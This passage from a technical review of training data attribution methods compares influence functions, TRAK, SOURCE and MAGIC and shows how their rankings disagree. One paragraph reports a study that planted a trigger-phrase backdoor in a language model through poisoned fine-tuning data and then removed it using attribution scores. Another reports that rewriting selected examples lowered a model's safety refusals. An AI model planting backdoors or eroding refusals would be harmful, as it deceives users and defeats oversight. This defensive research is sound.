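Geertsema and Geertsema tested the label derivative and upweighting influence by changing labels at random and refitting small neural networks. On three datasets with between 2,000 and one million examples, the label derivative predicted the shifts in the model's predictions with an R² between 0.99 and 1.00. Upweighting influence had a negative R² on all three, meaning it was less accurate than always predicting the average shift. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the R² was 0.92 for the label derivative and −0.20 for influence. They don't consider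 this a flaw in influence functions, which correctly measure sensitivity to weights, but it is a problem for anyone who uses them to decide which labels to correct.

### One step or full re-optimization

The training process affected the rankings much more than the choice between removal and small upweighting did. Li and colleagues compared the exact effect of one gradient step on an example with that of five steps, and the rankings were close (tau = 0.957). They then compared one step with the inverse-Hessian response, which describes where the parameters would settle after a tiny change in the example's weight. The tau was 0.043, so the two rankings ordered almost half of all pairs differently.

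A case with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let the curvature be 1 for the first parameter and 0.01 for the second, and let the query's gradient be (1, 0.2). Example A has the gradient (1, −0.2) and example B has (0.1, 0.3). The gradient dot products are 0.96 for A and 0.16 for B, so A helps the query more in the next step. With a damping of 0.01, as in the experiment, the inverse-Hessian score divides the first parameter's term in each dot product by 1.01 and the second parameter's term by 0.02. A then scores −1.01 and B scores 3.10. A is now harmful because re-optimization moves the second parameter much further than one step does.

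Five steps are too few to show this. With a step size of 0.1, each step covers only a thousandth of the remaining distance in a direction with curvature 0.01. Five steps therefore move the parameters four or five times as far as one step, in nearly the same direction, and the ranking hardly changes.

The top 5% of the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings still overlapped by 38%, compared with 5% expected by chance, but the order of the remaining examples was almost unrelated. Since exact removal and small upweighting give nearly the same results in this model, the low tau also suggests that gradient similarity predicts the effect of removal poorly here, even though the loss is convex and training is complete.

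### The behaviour measure

To isolate the effect of the behaviour measure, Li and colleagues kept the perturbation and the training process fixed at one exact gradient step. They compared the ranking by query loss with rankings by three other measures.

A soft margin compares the correct class with all the other classes combined. It gave the same ranking as the loss (tau = 1.000) because it always rises when the loss falls. Li and colleagues prove that two measures give the same ranking whenever one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Their proof assumes one query and a single counterfactual model for each training example. If training is random or there are several queries, the average loss and the average soft margin can rank examples differently.

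Scores for the hard margin, the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, had a tau of 0.747 with scores for the loss. Scores for the correct class's logit had a tau of only 0.408, and they had the same sign as the loss scores for just 57% of the examples. The correct class's logit doesn't reflect changes in the rival classes' logits, which also affect the loss. Suppose the query is a shirt that the model might mistake for a coat, and a training picture of a dress lowers both the shirt and coat logits. The picture is harmful when judged by the shirt logit. But if it lowers the coat logit more, the loss on the shirt can fall, which would make the picture helpful when judged by the loss.

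Switching from loss to logit reverses the order of about 30% of the pairs, while switching from removal to adding a fifth of an extra copy reverses about 1%. If two studies of a similar model differ in both choices, most of the disagreement between their rankings probably comes from the behaviour measure.

### A check on a small neural network

Li and colleagues repeated the comparisons on a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Most results were similar. Tau was 0.944 between the loss and the hard margin, and 0.501 between the loss and the logit. It was 0.970 between one step and five steps, and 0.058 between one step and the inverse-Hessian response.

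However, removal and upweighting no longer agreed. The tau was −0.052 when α added the equivalent of ten copies and 0.060 when it added 1,000. On FashionMNIST, the tau was still 0.914 with 20 extra copies. Li and colleagues describe the patterns on the two datasets as qualitatively the same, but they differ qualitatively in this comparison.

Two unrelated sets of scores should have the same sign about half the time, but these did for only 5% and 11% of the examples. This is probably because ordinary training had left the network short of a minimum, so any further optimization would have moved the query's loss in much the same direction, whichever example was removed or upweighted. Flipping the sign of one set to make removal and upweighting comparable then turns this shared movement into opposite scores. Without a correction for the shared movement, like the one Wei and colleagues make, the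 CIFAR-10 values are weak evidence that removal and upweighting have different meanings in a neural network.

### Finding bad training data

Exact scores for single examples take too much computation in larger models, so Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of behaviour measure affects how well scores find bad training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% of them with wrong labels, and scored each photograph for its effect on a separate set with trusted labels. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is close to 1 when the mislabelled photographs rank at the top and about 0.2 here when the ranking is random.

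TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities over saved versions of the model, had an AUPRC of 0.349 with the loss and 0.602 with the logit of the correct class. Retraining without the top 10% of its list raised test accuracy by 1.06 percentage points with the loss and 3.20 with the logit. But switching from the loss to the logit lowered the AUPRC of influence functions computed with LiSSA from 0.535 to 0.421, so the best measure depends on the method. These results concern usefulness, and a measure could do better either because it suits the task or because the method estimates it more accurately.

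In the experiment with science questions, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 responses, including 500 with wrong answers and 500 with irrelevant explanations. For finding the wrong answers, measures based on the answer letter had AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation had AUPRCs of 0.11 to 0.13, close to chance. For finding the irrelevant explanations, gradient similarity had an AUPRC of 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

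They also planted a backdoor in the model by adding 500 poisoned examples, which taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. The attack worked on 80.9% of the test questions designed to activate it. Retraining without the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest using the answer logit reduced this to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when exactly the poisoned examples were removed. When TracIn ranked examples using the loss on the whole response instead, the attack still worked 56.3% of the time on average after removal. With the answer logit, TracIn found a group whose removal had the intended effect, even though it is not designed to estimate removal.

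### Rescaled influence functions

Two scores can also disagree when both estimate the same quantity but one estimates it badly. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) examines why influence functions often underestimate the effect of actually removing an example. An example's leverage, h, is the share of the curvature in the direction it constrains that comes from the example itself. In logistic regression, dividing the standard estimate of the parameter shift by 1 − h corrects for the curvature lost when the example is removed, as dividing by ¾ did for the number 10.

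The correction is larger in high dimensions. Without a penalty, the leverages of the examples add up to the number of parameters, d, so the average leverage is d/n. With 512 parameters, the average leverage is 0.013 for 40,000 examples, which gives a correction of about 1%, and 0.32 for 1,600 examples, which gives a correction of about 47%. A penalty lowers the leverages and therefore the correction.

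Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method with weakly penalised logistic regression. For most datasets, the inputs were features from a frozen pretrained network.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and artificial sounds (ESC-50) | 1,600 | 512 |
| Cats and dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 |
| Trucks and cars | 9,600 | 2,048 |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| Spam and ordinary email (Enron) | 4,137 | 3,294 |
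| Film reviews (IMDB) | 40,000 | 512 |

On the first five datasets, they removed groups containing 0.1% to 5% of the training data, refitted the model and measured the changes in its predictions and losses. Some groups were random, some were clusters of similar examples, and some contained examples with high estimated influence. They predicted the changes for each group by adding up the rescaled shifts of its members. These predictions were close to the actual changes in almost every case, with some visible errors on ESC-50, while the standard predictions were usually too small.

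The experiments on film reviews varied the number of training examples. The standard and rescaled estimates were similar when examples far outnumbered features, and the standard estimate became less accurate as the training set shrank. The experiments on dog and fish pictures varied the penalty instead. The standard estimate was accurate only when the penalty was strong, because most of the curvature came from the penalty, which removing examples doesn't change.

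Researchers have often found that influence functions underestimate the effect of removing groups of examples but still rank the groups correctly. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that this happens when most examples have similar leverage, since every score is then too small by a similar factor. On the cat and dog pictures, even the ranking was wrong, while the rescaled estimate remained accurate. Scores can therefore rank groups differently from exact removal purely because of approximation error.

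*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives how these errors scale for logistic regression on Gaussian data with n much larger than d². When one example is removed, the error in the parameters scales as d^1.5/n² for the standard formula and d/n² for a Newton step, which for one example is the same as the rescaled formula. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the standard formula's error is √d times as large, or about 23 times for 512 features. For larger random groups of k examples, the paper also multiplies the summed shifts by n/(n − k), because removing the group removes about k/n of the curvature. In tests on synthetic data and the film reviews, this version was much more accurate than rescaling each example alone.

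Rescaling can still fail for an example with very high leverage if its loss is extrapolated linearly. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) compares the two formulas' estimates of how much an example's loss rises when that example is removed from training. In linear regression with a leverage of 0.9, the standard formula gives about 2% of the true rise and the Newton step about 18%. Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid this error in their main comparisons by calculating the loss at the predicted parameters.

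### What small convex models leave open

A clear difference between two exact scores in a convex model shows that they are not the same quantity in general. Agreement between scores is harder to extend to large models. The FashionMNIST model had about 2,000 training pictures of each class, so removal and slight upweighting may not agree as closely as they did there (tau of 0.980) for a fact that a language model learned from a single document.

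The accuracy of estimates in logistic regression may not carry over to neural networks. Some methods for networks reduce the problem to a linear one. For instance, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) starts from the closed-form removal estimate for logistic regression, then recasts a neural network problem as linear regression. A better formula can reduce the error within the linear problem, but not the error from replacing the network with it. In the rescaling experiments, the pretrained features stayed the same whatever data was removed, whereas removing text from a language model's training data could change the features.

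Part of Rubinstein and Hopkins's theory also covers non-convex models. It shows that, under certain conditions on the local curvature, the new loss has a minimum close to the one a Newton step predicts. They note that this does not guarantee that a training run will find that minimum. Comparisons in convex models cannot measure how often a network would end up somewhere else, because a convex model has only one minimum.

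## Retraining experiments on neural networks

No formula gives the exact effect of removing an example from a neural network's training data, so researchers retrain the network on changed data and check whether attribution scores predict the result. They have to decide how many examples to remove at a time, how to weight the remaining examples, and whether to repeat each run with new random seeds. These decisions define an estimand, just as they do for a score, so retraining is not a neutral test. A method can do well on one retraining benchmark and badly on another simply because only the first measures what the method estimates.

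### Noise in leave-one-out retraining

The most direct benchmark is leave-one-out removal. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much the resulting change in a query's loss depends on the random seed. They used training sets small enough to try every removal, with 150 images of three handwritten digits and 500 images from CIFAR-10. They trained a small convolutional network ten times on all the data and ten times without each example, keeping the last five checkpoints from each run, which gave 50 models with the example and 50 without it. They compared the models' losses on every test image, covering 135,000 pairs of training and test images for the digits and 250,000 for CIFAR-10.

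For each pair, they tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if removing the example had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value above 0.05 as indistinguishable from noise. The averages over all pairs were:

| What differed between runs | Three digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.331 | 0.692 |
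| Composition of the batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

On the digits, a typical example had a consistent effect when every run began from the same starting values, but noise outweighed that effect when the starting values varied. On CIFAR-10, noise outweighed the effect whether or not the starting values were fixed. More complex models were also noisier. With the starting values fixed, the average p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 for the small network to 0.786 for a vision transformer. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with stable effects, but these were rare. They recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

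The p-values do not measure what share of an effect persists with a new seed. They also seem badly calibrated. If removal never had any effect, the p-values from a sound test would average 0.5, so 0.692 is too high even for pure noise. This may be because the models trained with and without an example shared their starting values, which could make the average difference vary less than the test assumes. The table is more reliable for ranking settings by noise than for estimating how noisy each one is.

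Averaging over the 50 models did not make attribution scores match the effects of removal. On the digits, the average scores from influence functions and gradient similarity did not correlate with the average effect of leaving an example out, but they correlated with the effect of one extra training step. Ten seeds may be too few, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed hundreds of runs before single removals became predictable. Still, the correlation with a single step suggests that the mismatch is also due to these methods estimating something other than the effect of removal.

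### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, which is easier to detect above the noise. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a benchmark based on this, called the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Computing it for one query takes four steps:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training set, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably several times, and record the average behaviour on the query.
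3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the results.

With f(S) as the measured behaviour after training on subset S, and τᵢ as the score of example zᵢ,

LDS = ρ( [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)], [Σ τᵢ over S₁, …, Σ τᵢ over Sₘ] )

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares the two orderings but not the sizes of the gaps. A method's LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries. For scores that measure the effect of removal, adding up the scores of the examples left out is equivalent.

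For example, a training set might contain four documents. Documents A and B state the same fact, C hints at it slightly, and D is irrelevant. The loss on a query about the fact is 0.2 if the model was trained on A, B or both, and 1.0 if it was trained on neither. Training on C lowers the loss by a further 0.1, so a model trained on all four has a loss of 0.1.

Leave-one-out removal gives C a score of +0.1 and the other three documents a score of zero. A and B score zero because the model still learns the fact from one when the other is missing. A second method trains the model on every pair of documents. Each document's score is the average loss of the three runs without it minus the average loss of the three runs with it, which gives A and B +0.23, C −0.17 and D −0.30. The last two columns show the sum of the scores of the two documents left out.

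| Documents kept | Actual loss | Leave-one-out prediction | Average-effect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.47 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0 | −0.07 |
| A and D | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0 | −0.07 |
| B and D | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| C and D | 0.9 | 0 | +0.47 |

The LDS is 0.32 for the leave-one-out scores and 0.64 for the average effects. If the benchmark removes one document at a time instead of two, the LDS rises to 1.00 for the leave-one-out scores and falls to −0.27 for the average effects. Both sets of scores are exact. Losing one copy of the fact has no effect on a model trained on everything else, but it has a large effect in training sets half the size, where the other copy is often missing too. The estimand therefore depends on the share of data removed.

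The average effects also make C look harmful, although adding C to any training set lowers the loss. This is because the subsets have a fixed size, so C takes a place that A or B could have had. As with a mixture perturbation, the score measures an example's effect relative to the examples it displaces. Even the average effects have an LDS below 1, because A and B substitute for each other and a sum of separate scores can't represent that.

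A high LDS also does not show that a method's scores have the right zero point. All the subsets have the same size, so adding a constant to every score shifts every prediction by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. The upweighting and mixture derivatives in the earlier example with a penalty would get the same LDS, even though the number 3 raises the fit under one and lowers it under the other. The LDS cannot show whether a method separates helpful examples from harmful ones, or whether its predictions have the right size.

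### From datamodels to TRAK

The most direct way to get a high LDS is to fit the scores to retraining results. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained many models on random subsets and used regression to find the scores whose sums best predicted the outputs. A penalty on the absolute size of the scores kept most of them near zero. On CIFAR-10, the fitted sums almost perfectly predicted the average output of 100 models trained on each new subset. This is strong evidence that additive scores can describe a neural network's average response to random changes in its training data.

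Datamodels take too much computation for most purposes. Park and colleagues estimate that accurate ones can require tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. They treat them as an "oracle" and designed TRAK to approach the accuracy of datamodels with a handful of trained models. TRAK replaces the network with a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output, compressed by a random projection. It then applies a logistic regression formula for the effect of removing a training example, averages the results over several models trained on random subsets, and sets small scores to zero.

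TRAK was tested by training five models on each of 100 subsets containing half the training data and averaging the linear datamodeling score (LDS) over 2,000 queries. It did about as well as datamodels on image and text classifiers while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Influence functions and gradient similarity did much worse.

This result supports the claim that TRAK predicts how the average model trained on half the data depends on which half it gets. TRAK's design suits this task, because it trains its own models on random subsets and uses cross-validation to set the threshold for small scores at whatever value gives the highest LDS. Park and colleagues also dropped the leverage correction from the removal formula because it made little difference in their experiments, whereas Rubinstein and Hopkins found it essential for predicting the size of group effects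 in high-dimensional logistic regression. A method's LDS doesn't fall if its predicted effects are all too small by the same factor.

### Differentiating through the training run

Influence functions and TRAK work from finished models, whereas unrolled differentiation covers the whole training run, so it can account for early stopping, the learning rate and when the example appeared. The exact method requires the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a less demanding approximation called SOURCE, which used only six saved models in the paper's experiments.

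SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the average curvature and gradients as constant within each one. For a segment of K steps with step size η, in a direction with curvature c, it estimates the effect of removing an example with average gradient ḡ as

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × [(1 − e^(−ηKc)) / c] × ḡ

In directions of high curvature, the bracket is close to 1/c, as in an influence function. In nearly flat directions, it is close to ηK, so the result is a sum of ordinary gradient steps. The formula therefore behaves much like an influence function with a damping of 1/(ηK). Researchers usually tune damping by hand, but here η and K determine it, and it decreases as training gets longer.

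An unfinished fit to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates the difference. Starting from 0, ten steps of size 0.1 on the average loss, without a penalty, bring the fit to 2.61. If the 10 has zero weight throughout and the other numbers keep theirs, the fit reaches 1.08, a change of −1.52. An influence function computed at 2.61 predicts −1.85, because it assumes training runs to the minimum. Exact unrolling predicts −1.36, and SOURCE with a single segment gives the same value to two decimal places. The remaining error comes from extrapolating a small change in weight to full removal.

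Segments also let SOURCE handle models trained in stages, such as a language model that first learns from web text and then from instructions. Each later segment multiplies the effect of a web page by e^(−ηKc), where c is the curvature, so later training erases the effect in high-curvature directions and mostly preserves it in flat ones. An influence function computed on the combined data would treat the final model as optimal for both stages.

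Bae and colleagues measured SOURCE's LDS, retraining up to 100 times per subset. They also retrained without the top-ranked examples to see whether a correct prediction became wrong. SOURCE beat existing methods on both tests, especially for models that had not converged or were trained in stages. Bae and colleagues caution that a method that predicts retraining better may not be better at tasks such as finding mislabelled data.

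### Exact derivatives with the seed fixed

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight. The method trains the model once, then works backwards through every update. To save memory, it stores a few intermediate states and recomputes the others.

Tests of MAGIC left out random subsets of 1% of the training data. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the loss, which a high LDS does not require.

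These results hold the starting values, the order of the data and every other source of randomness fixed, so that the original and retrained models differ only in the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. They justify it by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(prediction − result)²] = (prediction − mean result)² + variance of the result

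The mean and variance are over random seeds. Better attribution can shrink the first part of the error but not the variance. With the seed fixed, the variance is zero, so a perfect prediction becomes possible.

Fixing the seed also means predicting how this particular run would have turned out, rather than how models trained this way tend to behave. TRAK, one of the existing methods in the comparison, estimates the average over seeds. Even a perfect estimate of that average could have an LDS below 1 here if different seeds respond differently to the same removal. Some of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25 may therefore come from specification mismatch, but the experiment does not show how much. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds would also give the average, but that a perfect prediction of the average would not describe any single run.

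The scores decline as more data is removed, and the drop is clear by 20%, because predicting the effect of removal still means extrapolating from the derivative. Random removal also rarely takes out every copy of duplicated information. If two training documents state the same fact, a random 1% removal takes out both about once in 10,000 draws. An LDS near 1 is therefore almost no evidence of what would happen if someone deliberately removed every copy.

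Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard procedures are not. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

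In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by running the backward pass on combinations of queries. They found that the best combinations depend on the accuracy measure. Queries with large scores matter most for minimizing squared error across the full table of exact scores, while all queries count equally for maximizing average LDS. The researchers developed MAGE for the first aim and SPELL for the second, and each beat existing methods on its own objective for an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. The choice of accuracy measure therefore affects which method is best even when removal, retraining and the seed are fixed.

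### Sources of error along the trajectory

Most attribution methods that follow the training run are approximate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) traces these methods' errors. Its reference is a run that leaves an example out of the update at one training step, then continues with everything else unchanged. This is narrower than leave-one-out removal, because an example that the model sees in several passes stays in the other passes.

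Deng and colleagues found a large error in existing formulas, which assume plain gradient descent. Developers usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam that carries information about past gradients from step to step and rescales each parameter's update. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared both it and the gradient descent version with actual retraining. The table gives the rank correlation at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for three of their four settings.

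| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

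Both formulas estimate the same quantity, so the improvement comes from a lower approximation error. Most of the remaining error comes from linearising the updates. It grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training, because each step adds a little more. Near the end of a run, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly.

The correlation of 0.276 for Llama does not show that this method is worse than MAGIC, which scored 0.97 on Gemma. Deng and colleagues rank single examples by the effect of skipping each one once, while Ilyas and Engstrom rank random groups by the effect of removing each group from the whole run. The models, data and learning rates also differ.

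Accumulated error also affects data selection. Deng and colleagues chose training examples during a run by predicting their effect on validation loss a set number of steps later (the horizon). On MNIST, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A score with a short horizon leaves out later effects, but selecting data with it can still work better than using an inaccurate estimate of the effect on the final model.

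### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

Retraining on random subsets tests whether scores are accurate across the whole training set, but someone who wants to change a model's behaviour will pick the examples with the most extreme scores. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* for abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). They fine-tuned four open-weight language models on 64,000 instruction-response pairs. They used influence functions computed with EK-FAC to score each example for its effect on the probability of abstaining on 300 unanswerable questions, then picked the 1,600 most helpful and the 1,600 most harmful.

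They retrained each model after deleting one of these groups or doubling its weight, and compared the results with the same changes to random groups. Doubling the weight of the helpful examples or deleting the harmful ones should have made a model abstain more often. The effects were weak, changed during training and were sometimes in the opposite direction. The selected examples had no reliable advantage over random ones. Neither using other weights nor selecting 800 or 3,200 examples produced a consistent pattern.

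Luo and colleagues then kept the instructions in the same groups but replaced each response with a statement that the model could not answer. The table shows how often the retrained models abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
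| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples increased abstention more than rewriting random ones in all eight comparisons. Replacing the responses with statements of willingness to answer made the models abstain less. Both effects generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. However, increasing abstention also made the models decline more questions that they should have answered.

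Koh and Liang's formula for replacing one example with another helps explain the contrast. Deleting an example removes the old response's effect on the parameters, while rewriting it also adds the new response's effect, which the original score does not include. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new responses, the examples that had scored as harmful scored as helpful. They say that rewriting is not a larger version of the change that influence functions estimate.

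The selection still mattered, probably because it found relevant instructions. Many of the selected examples were about unanswerable questions, such as one asking for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Ranking by the absolute value of the influence worked about as well as ranking by its sign, and a ranking computed with OLMo2-1B also found good examples to rewrite for the other three models. Neither result would be expected if the scores were useful mainly for predicting how each original response affected a particular model.

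A further test on safety refusals in OLMo2-7B gave similar results. The original model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.841. Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly helped refusal lowered the score to 0.816. Rewriting those examples to comply lowered it to 0.416, but doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631, so about half the drop did not depend on which examples were chosen.

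The failure of deletion and upweighting is harder to interpret. These changes are much closer to what an influence function estimates, so the failure is evidence against using the scores to choose which examples to delete or upweight. But the scores were based on the probability of certain short replies, while the researchers measured how often a judge classified a free response as an abstention. They also changed 1,600 examples at once, and the other 62,400 may produce much the same behaviour. We cannot tell from this experiment how much of the failure comes from inaccurate scores and how much from these differences.

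### Removal with retraining as a single standard

There is a good case for judging every attribution method by whether it predicts the effect of removing examples and retraining the model. The claim that a model would have behaved differently without an example is clear, and anyone with the data, the code and enough computing power can check it. This standard does not depend on any method's formula, whereas the proximal Bregman response function was built to match influence functions. If researchers could each choose their own reference, they could always choose one that their method matches.

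Park and colleagues add that the usual alternatives are worse, because judging retrieved examples by eye is subjective and results on a task such as finding mislabelled data may depend on details of the task. MAGIC strengthens the case for retraining tests by showing that the results of retraining neural networks can be predicted accurately, at least for small random removals with a fixed seed, which makes poor results on such tests harder to excuse now than in 2022.

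The main difficulty is that removal with retraining can be defined in several ways. In the example with four documents, removing two documents instead of one reversed the order of two sets of exact scores. The reference also depends on whether one fixes the seed or averages over seeds, and on whether one renormalises the remaining weights. If every method had to predict retraining, whoever designs the benchmark would make all these choices.

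The choice of behaviour measure would also remain open. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group of examples by how much more uncertain the prediction for a query would become without them. The paper estimates this with a simplified statistical model of the network, in which the score has no sign and does not depend on the examples' labels. A correctly labelled image and a mislabelled copy of it would therefore get the same score, although removing one could raise the query's loss and removing the other could lower it.

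Removing one document at a time can also be uninformative when data is redundant. If two publishers supply the same fact, removing either one's document changes nothing, so both score zero for something the model learned only from them. Removing both documents together fixes this, but requires first deciding which documents to group. The experiments by Luo and colleagues show another limitation, which is that the effect of deleting an example can be a poor guide to the effect of correcting it.

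Removal with retraining is a better standard for claims than for methods. Anyone who claims that a model would have behaved differently without certain data should have to predict the result of retraining without it, and should state how much data is removed, how the remaining examples are weighted and whether the seed is fixed. Someone who uses scores to choose which responses to rewrite needs to test them by rewriting those responses and retraining instead.

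## Disagreement between methods on language models

Because retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, researchers usually check attribution scores in ways that need less. They compare methods with each other, or they take text known to state a fact and see whether a method ranks it near the top.

These comparisons often include methods that involve no change to training. Lexical methods, such as BM25, TF-IDF and Jaccard similarity, compare the words of two texts. TF-IDF gives rare words more weight, while Jaccard similarity is the share of all the words in two texts that appear in both. Embedding methods use a separate model to turn each text into a vector and score documents by how close their vectors are. Hidden-state methods do the same with the internal activations of the model under study. All of these methods take much less compute than influence functions, so it matters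 whether they can be used instead.

### Twelve methods on the same documents

Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods from four families.

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw gradients; gradients scaled to unit length; gradients rescaled as in Adam; gradients multiplied by an approximate inverse Hessian |
| Hidden states | Final-layer state of the last token; average final-layer state; a summary of attention patterns |
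| Embeddings | Two embedding models with 8 billion parameters each |
| Word overlap | BM25; Jaccard similarity; TF-IDF |

One study fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and fact tracing. It compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models. Its lexical scoring is unusual because it describes each document by its BM25, Jaccard or TF-IDF scores against all the others, so two documents count as similar if they share words with the same third documents.

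One of their measures is rank correlation, computed for each query and then averaged. Another is pairwise predictability, which tests whether one method's scores can be used to predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents, fitted a simple prediction rule to 80% of them and tested it on the rest, where guessing would be right half the time.

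Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for pairs of methods in the same family. Across families, only pairs of a lexical method and an embedding method exceeded 0.65. Some pairs within a family were also weak. On the general instructions, the Adam-rescaled gradients predicted the Hessian-based score's choices with an accuracy of only 0.56, which was 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other four datasets.

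Rank correlations were lower overall. Only the embedding models clearly correlated more with each other than with methods from other families, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The grouping into families was fairly stable across models and datasets. When Schoenegger and Roth clustered the methods separately for each model and dataset, the average correlation between clusterings was 0.71 to 0.80, depending on the measure.

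Schoenegger and Roth also read the five nearest neighbours of selected documents under four of the methods. BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates. Raw gradients, hidden states and embeddings often put refusals of unsafe requests beside statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, despite their unrelated topics. Both kinds of document teach a fixed way of responding. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that word overlap alone may be a weak basis for attributing what a model learns from instructions. That is plausible, and the comparison does show how the methods differ. But they did not retrain any model without the neighbours, so it does not show which neighbours affected the model.

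### High predictability with almost no correlation

Gradient similarity and the Hessian-based score had negligible rank correlation, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth infer that the inverse Hessian changes the scores systematically while preserving information about which of two documents matters more, but the test's design supports a narrower conclusion.

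The prediction rule has one coefficient and no intercept. For any pair of documents, it can only follow the first method's order or reverse it, and the fit chooses whichever works better for that query. Kendall's tau counts the same kind of pairs. If the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, the accuracy of the rule is approximately

accuracy ≈ (1 + |τ|) / 2

Predictability therefore measures the strength of the rank correlation for each query but ignores its sign. Two queries are enough to show the consequences:

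| Order of the two rankings | Average tau | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Same on both queries | +1 | 1.0 |
| Reversed on both queries | −1 | 1.0 |
| Same on one query, reversed on the other | 0 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated on both queries | 0 | 0.5 |

An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to an average |τ| of about 0.5, and an accuracy of 0.65 to about 0.3. If predictability is high while the average correlation is near zero, the two methods must rank documents similarly for some queries and in roughly opposite orders for others. The sign of the correlation could also differ between datasets or models, because the published averages combine all of them.

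Sign conventions could play a part. The paper's influence formula has Koh and Liang's minus sign, which gives a helpful document a negative score, whereas gradient similarity gives it a positive one. In the appendix on the Hessian-based score, Schoenegger and Roth explain how they approximate the inverse Hessian but do not mention correcting the sign. An uncorrected minus sign would reverse the ranking for every query, which would make a strong positive correlation strongly negative but leave a near-zero correlation near zero. A uniform sign flip may therefore be present but can't explain the result by itself. This is an inference from the formulas, and the researchers' published code could confirm or refute it.

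The result is more surprising because Schoenegger and Roth use the DataInf approximation. Its scores were nearly proportional to the gradient dot product in tests by Wei and colleagues, so one would expect a strong correlation, positive or negative depending on the sign convention.

A third measure, which tests whether two methods represent the same documents as similar to each other, also showed high agreement between gradients and the Hessian-based version. It ignores sign too, because reversing every vector in one method leaves the dot products between those vectors unchanged. Agreement that ignores sign would not help someone who wanted to use gradient scores, which take less compute, to shortlist documents for the Hessian-based method. Without knowing the sign for each query, they could keep documents from the wrong end of the ranking.

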